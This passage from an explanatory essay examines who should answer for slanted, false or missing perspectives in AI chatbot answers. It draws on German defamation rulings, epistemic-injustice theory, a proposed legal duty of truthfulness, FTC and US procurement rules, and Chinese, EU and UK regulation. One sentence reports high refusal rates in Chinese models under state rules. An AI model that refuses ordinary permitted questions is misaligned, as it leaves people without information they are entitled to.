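Correcting a false statement promptly limits the harm but does not always end the case. Google's overviews had changed by the time of the Munich judgment, and some warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still issued its order, because Google could not rule out that the old claims would return and had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. Court papers published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, describe a similar dispute over a company's own chatbot. The company called the false answers a regrettable technical error and took steps to prevent them, but it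 would not sign an undertaking, and the claimant sued. American courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of actual malice, so a prompt correction helps the defence.

Correcting a model is harder than deleting a web page, because there may be no single sentence to remove. A developer could block the false claim, check answers about that person against their sources, or stop the model from discussing the person. The last option is the simplest and carries the least legal risk, but it could remove the bus driver from every answer about the election.

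### Who can sue?

Defamation law protects the people and firms that a statement identifies. LG München I allowed both publishers to sue because the overview named them, but it rejected part of their claim. The publishers wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but the overview did not contain it. At most, readers might have formed that opinion from the text, and the court held that it could not forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves.

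Many faults in AI answers therefore fall outside these laws. If a chatbot gives the wrong figure for what the bus tax would cost a homeowner, the statement is false but doesn't damage anyone's reputation. If it takes all its facts about the buses from the mayor's campaign site, every sentence may still be true. The bus driver could sue over an invented conviction, but would have no false statement to show a court if the answer covered only the other two candidates.

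## Should developers answer for slanted or missing perspectives?

Someone whom a chatbot leaves out of an answer about an election can't sue, but might still want the developer to explain the omission. A journalist might want to test how often such omissions happen and see which pages the system read. Some voters might want the company fined. A developer is answerable if it gives reasons, open to inspection if it lets outsiders check its system, and punishable if it can lose money or contracts.

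Public rules, open training data, penalties for slant and a definition of balance can each exist without the others. OpenAI and Anthropic explain their rules in public, but outsiders can't see the full text their models learned from. A government could cancel a contract over a slanted answer without saying what a balanced answer would be.

### Who does a missing perspective wrong?

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as sources of knowledge or in their ability to understand their own lives. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies her account to AI models.

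Fricker distinguishes two forms of epistemic injustice. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give somebody's word too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Kay and colleagues' example is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, but officials dismissed them until academic researchers found high levels of lead. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of somebody's experience, so that the person may be unable to explain it in a way others can follow. Transgender people have often faced this where few others understand that gender can vary.

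Kay and colleagues divide each form in two for generative AI.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudice from its training text | ChatGPT repeated a claim that grieving families from the Parkland school shooting were hired actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit others | Users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to making racist images with Bing Image Creator |
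| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the cultural understanding to portray an experience | Midjourney gave Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors the wide smiles of American group photos |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get different information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |

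The airstrike example is better evidence than the Parkland text because it came from an ordinary question, and later studies found similar differences between languages. The Parkland text came from a NewsGuard test that asked ChatGPT to write false stories, and Kay and colleagues accept that this was a simulation.

Whether a model can commit testimonial injustice is also debatable. Fricker's account requires prejudice, and a model that gives more weight to an election office than to an anonymous username may be following a sensible rule. Germani and Spitale's experiment is closer to Fricker's account, because models gave the same statements lower scores when the writer was described as being from China.

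The theory helps explain why a developer's responsibility can grow over time. Kay and colleagues use the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for continuing to misunderstand people after they have explained their experience. Suppose a chatbot keeps describing the town's bus passengers as too poor to own a car. At first, the developer may not know. But if passengers send in a hundred such answers, along with evidence that half of the passengers own cars, a developer who leaves the description unchanged has chosen to do so.

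Fricker also argues that everyone loses when people ignore somebody's knowledge. The bus driver may know better than anyone why the Sunday service runs late, so our voter has a complaint too.

### The case for making developers answer

Developers make many of the choices that shape an answer, such as the threshold for a quality filter, the rules for post-training and which search index to use. Most don't make these choices to favour a candidate, but a company can owe people an explanation for effects it didn't intend. Developers also earn money from the answers, partly by using other people's reporting and testimony.

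People left out of a chatbot's answers have little chance to reply. A local newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, so a candidate it ignores can notice, write to the editor or complain to a rival paper. A chatbot answers each voter separately and in private. A candidate can test it, but can't see what it told anyone else or add a response to those conversations. Switching chatbots may not help the voter either, since different models often take similar stances.

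Roa Powell of the think tank IPPR makes a related argument in its *Revealed* (2026), where she describes AI tools as becoming "the front door to news" and says a handful of companies control it. The argument is stronger for news than for elections, because few people have so far asked chatbots how to vote.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes an ambitious remedy, a legal duty on providers to make models that tell the truth. The duty is aimed at "careless speech", meaning answers that are plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. The concept draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether it is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order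 to hide it.

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors and simplifications that even experts miss than about obvious fabrications. Although one answer with such flaws does little damage, they argue that millions could gradually make public knowledge poorer and more uniform, much as small amounts of pollution add up.

They found only narrow duties to tell the truth in European law, most of which bind particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The EU's product liability rules, for instance, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, and an oversimplified account of a bus tax causes none of these. A claimant would also struggle to prove which answer caused what harm. The German ruling on Google's autocomplete looked more promising to them because the court accepted that users expect the suggestions to have some basis in fact, but that case concerned damage to reputation.

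They therefore propose a new duty for developers to align their models with the truth and draw on plural and representative sources, instead of relying on how often a statement appears in the training data. Developers would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this, consult local people about especially contentious topics, and involve the public in retraining models and setting limits on answers.

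Wachter and colleagues define truth by the procedure people use to investigate, debate and justify a claim, so no company or government would be its sole judge. For the bus tax, a developer might have to show that the system read the county's figures and both campaigns' arguments and checked the cost to a typical household. The developer would not have to show that the answer reached an approved conclusion.

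The procedural approach avoids an official list of truths but makes the duty hard to enforce, because two developers could follow equally careful procedures and get different answers. Using varied sources can also conflict with accuracy, as when one of them is the campaign leaflet that wrongly claims a $380 tax bill. Wachter and colleagues consider liability the strongest route to such a duty, but they also describe the harm as cumulative and hard to measure, which makes it a poor fit for lawsuits. The reporting requirements look more practical, because a regulator can check whether a company has published its methods and doesn't have to measure the damage from each answer.

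### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody has a neutral standard for a balanced answer, because developers can reasonably pursue different aims. This is a serious problem for punishing slant but less of one for holding developers answerable, because a developer can state its aim and outsiders can test whether its models meet it. Since a company could publish only vague aims, the stated aim would have to be specific enough for a model to fail the test.

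Some omissions can be recognized without a theory of balance. If three candidates are on the ballot and an answer meant to cover the race names only two, the answer is incomplete, whatever anyone thinks of the candidates.

Developers also share responsibility with the writers who produced the training text, the publishers who blocked crawlers, the contractors who ranked answers, and any business that added its own system prompt. Developers are still responsible for their own part. OpenAI is not at fault for respecting the BBC's block, but it could tell readers that ChatGPT doesn't use the BBC. The developer is usually the only party that can examine both the training and the finished model.

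Someone who asks for the case against a bus tax should get a one-sided essay, and the developer shouldn't have to answer for its slant. That reasoning doesn't cover slant the user didn't request, and the models in IssueBench also took sides without being asked to.

Another objection is that the answers may be protected speech. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects model-written text. The dispute became more concrete in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, proposed a policy on AI accuracy. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect.

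In principle, this would punish deception, not slant. Another law firm, Reed Smith, explains that the FTC counts a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect that person's decisions. A taxpayers' group that openly offered a chatbot arguing against the bus tax would probably be safe, but one that presented the same chatbot as a neutral "election helper" might not be.

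The digital-rights group EFF (2026) and other organisations objected that the FTC would still have to decide which answers are accurate enough. They consider this a judgement about viewpoints and a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. They argue that requiring disclaimers makes the problem worse. They also fear that vague rules would let officials informally pressure developers.

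The proposal's origins add to that concern. Arnold & Porter explain that an executive order by President Trump had instructed the FTC to show how consumer law could override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive consumers by obeying a state law that protects them. The federal government could use even a reasonable rule against hidden steering mainly to override state laws it dislikes.

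The best argument against punishment is probably that any agency that can fine a developer for slant can also push the developer's models towards the government's own opinions, and readers might never find out. Supporters of accountability can answer that leaving developers alone gives a few companies the same power, but no company can impose its standard on its competitors' chatbots, as a government can. This danger is greater with penalties for opinions than with duties to disclose, although officials can also misuse disclosure by punishing what it reveals.

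### What governments have done

Governments have taken very different approaches, and they disagree most about who should judge the answers.

| Measure | Applies to | Who judges balance? |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | Models that federal agencies buy | The agency that buys the model |
| China's 2023 measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | State regulators |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | The company first, then outside auditors and regulators |
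| British rules for Google | Google's search services | Nobody, because the rules concern competition |

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that they don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

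Trump's order first cites a real fault, an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings in its images. But the order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. A developer might therefore appear to break the neutrality principle by stopping its model from mostly casting students named Maria as strugglers, but leaving the pattern alone would continue what Kay and colleagues call an injustice. The order also classes unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological concepts, although researchers study both empirically, so a truthful answer about that research could seem to violate neutrality.

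Russell Vought, the White House budget director, put the order into practice in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and changes made to satisfy other governments. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

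Most of this is inspection rather than control over wording. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the guidance resembles the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described the order as aimed mainly at DEI. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. If an agency receives only the vendor's own bias tests, it learns only how the model did on questions the vendor chose.

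The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing contracts for much of the government, reworded its draft AI clause several times and had removed the reference to DEI by June 2026. But Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that the draft still barred contractors from embedding ideological judgements through training data, system prompts or the documents a model retrieves. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the draft. The disputed terms included "unbiased AI principles".

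The final version drops most of that language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The GSA has relaxed what developers must promise while keeping broad power to act on what it finds. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, gives 19 October 2026 as the starting date, with formal rulemaking to follow.

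The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance treats compliance with the two principles as mandatory and supplies contract language that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Different parts of the government therefore use different wording for the same policy.

None of these rules directly governs the chatbot our voter uses. In his order, Trump advises caution about regulating AI in the private market, and a government generally has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what others may read. But a developer may not want to maintain separate models for officials and the public, so the terms of federal contracts could affect the answers everyone gets.

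China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

The Chinese measures contain duties that many critics of AI companies would support, such as preventing discrimination and making answers more accurate. But they also make the state's political values the standard and let the state decide who has met it. This gives developers a reason to refuse any question that might cause trouble, which is consistent with the high refusal rates that researchers found in Chinese models. The American purchasing rules also let officials judge ideology, but a developer can decline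 to sell to the government and still offer its model to the public.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce several risks, including negative effects on civic debate and elections. They must pay for independent audits every year and publish reports on the results. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

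The Act doesn't prescribe an opinion, and its wording is broad enough to include answers that are true but leave out a candidate. But a company makes the first assessment and may define the risk narrowly. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2024 that the Act suited language models badly. They were unsure whether it covered a service such as ChatGPT, though they expected it to cover a model built into a large search engine. They also thought that subtle, unintentional errors didn't fit the Act's approach to disinformation, which focuses on threats such as foreign interference.

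Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has approached the issue through Google's market power. In October 2025 it gave Google's search business a special status that lets the CMA set rules for it, including for AI Overviews. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search results. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, told IPPR that the CMA must stop Google from using its dominance to get material for its AI products for free.

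This approach leaves officials out of decisions about balance, but better treatment of publishers may not produce better answers. If many newspapers withdraw, the remaining sources could be less varied and less reliable. IPPR therefore wants AI companies to pay for news through collective licences that include a wide range of publishers. It also proposes standard "nutrition labels" showing where an answer came from, and public money for an AI news service led by the BBC.

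Collective licences could help a two-person local paper that can't negotiate alone, but not the bus driver, who has no newspaper to license. It is also unclear who would decide what is balanced in a BBC-led service.

### Narrower remedies

Outside audits can measure a slant or omission without settling what a perfect answer would be. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about the town's election 400 times and the bus driver appears in 240 answers, or 60%, while the mayor appears in 392, or 98%. The margin of error for the driver's share is

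1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 percentage points, if the answers are independent. Chance therefore can't explain the gap. The audit doesn't identify the cause, but it gives the driver a specific result that the developer can explain or correct.

Auditors would need to test the public product, not just the API. They should also publish their questions, which the GSA's clause does not commit the government to do for its own tests. Several auditors with different politics would be better than one, because they would probably choose different topics.

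A published source policy would let readers and auditors compare a developer's practice with its promises. It could state which kinds of source a tool prefers for which subjects, which major publishers it can't use, and whether licensing deals affect what it cites. But publishing every detail would help groups such as the one behind the Town Courier design pages that the system treats as reliable. A developer could avoid much of that risk by disclosing only its general preferences and exclusions, not the exact weights behind those preferences.

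Correction procedures work well for false statements but less well for omissions, which leave no text to correct. After the German rulings, Grünecker advised AI companies to trace answers to their sources, investigate complaints and correct or suppress inaccurate text. When an answer leaves someone out, the developer could check whether the search found that person's page, explain why the answer didn't use it, and test the question again after making a change. Under Vought's guidance, a general inbox is enough to meet the requirement for user feedback. A useful complaints procedure would also need a deadline and a reply with reasons.

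Campaigns would probably use such a procedure to demand more favourable coverage. A developer can limit this by setting the rule before anyone complains. For elections, the rule could require every answer that introduces the candidates to name everyone on the official ballot and link to it. That would put the bus driver back into the answer without anyone having to judge the driver's policies. But there is no comparable list of all the reasonable opinions about a bus tax.
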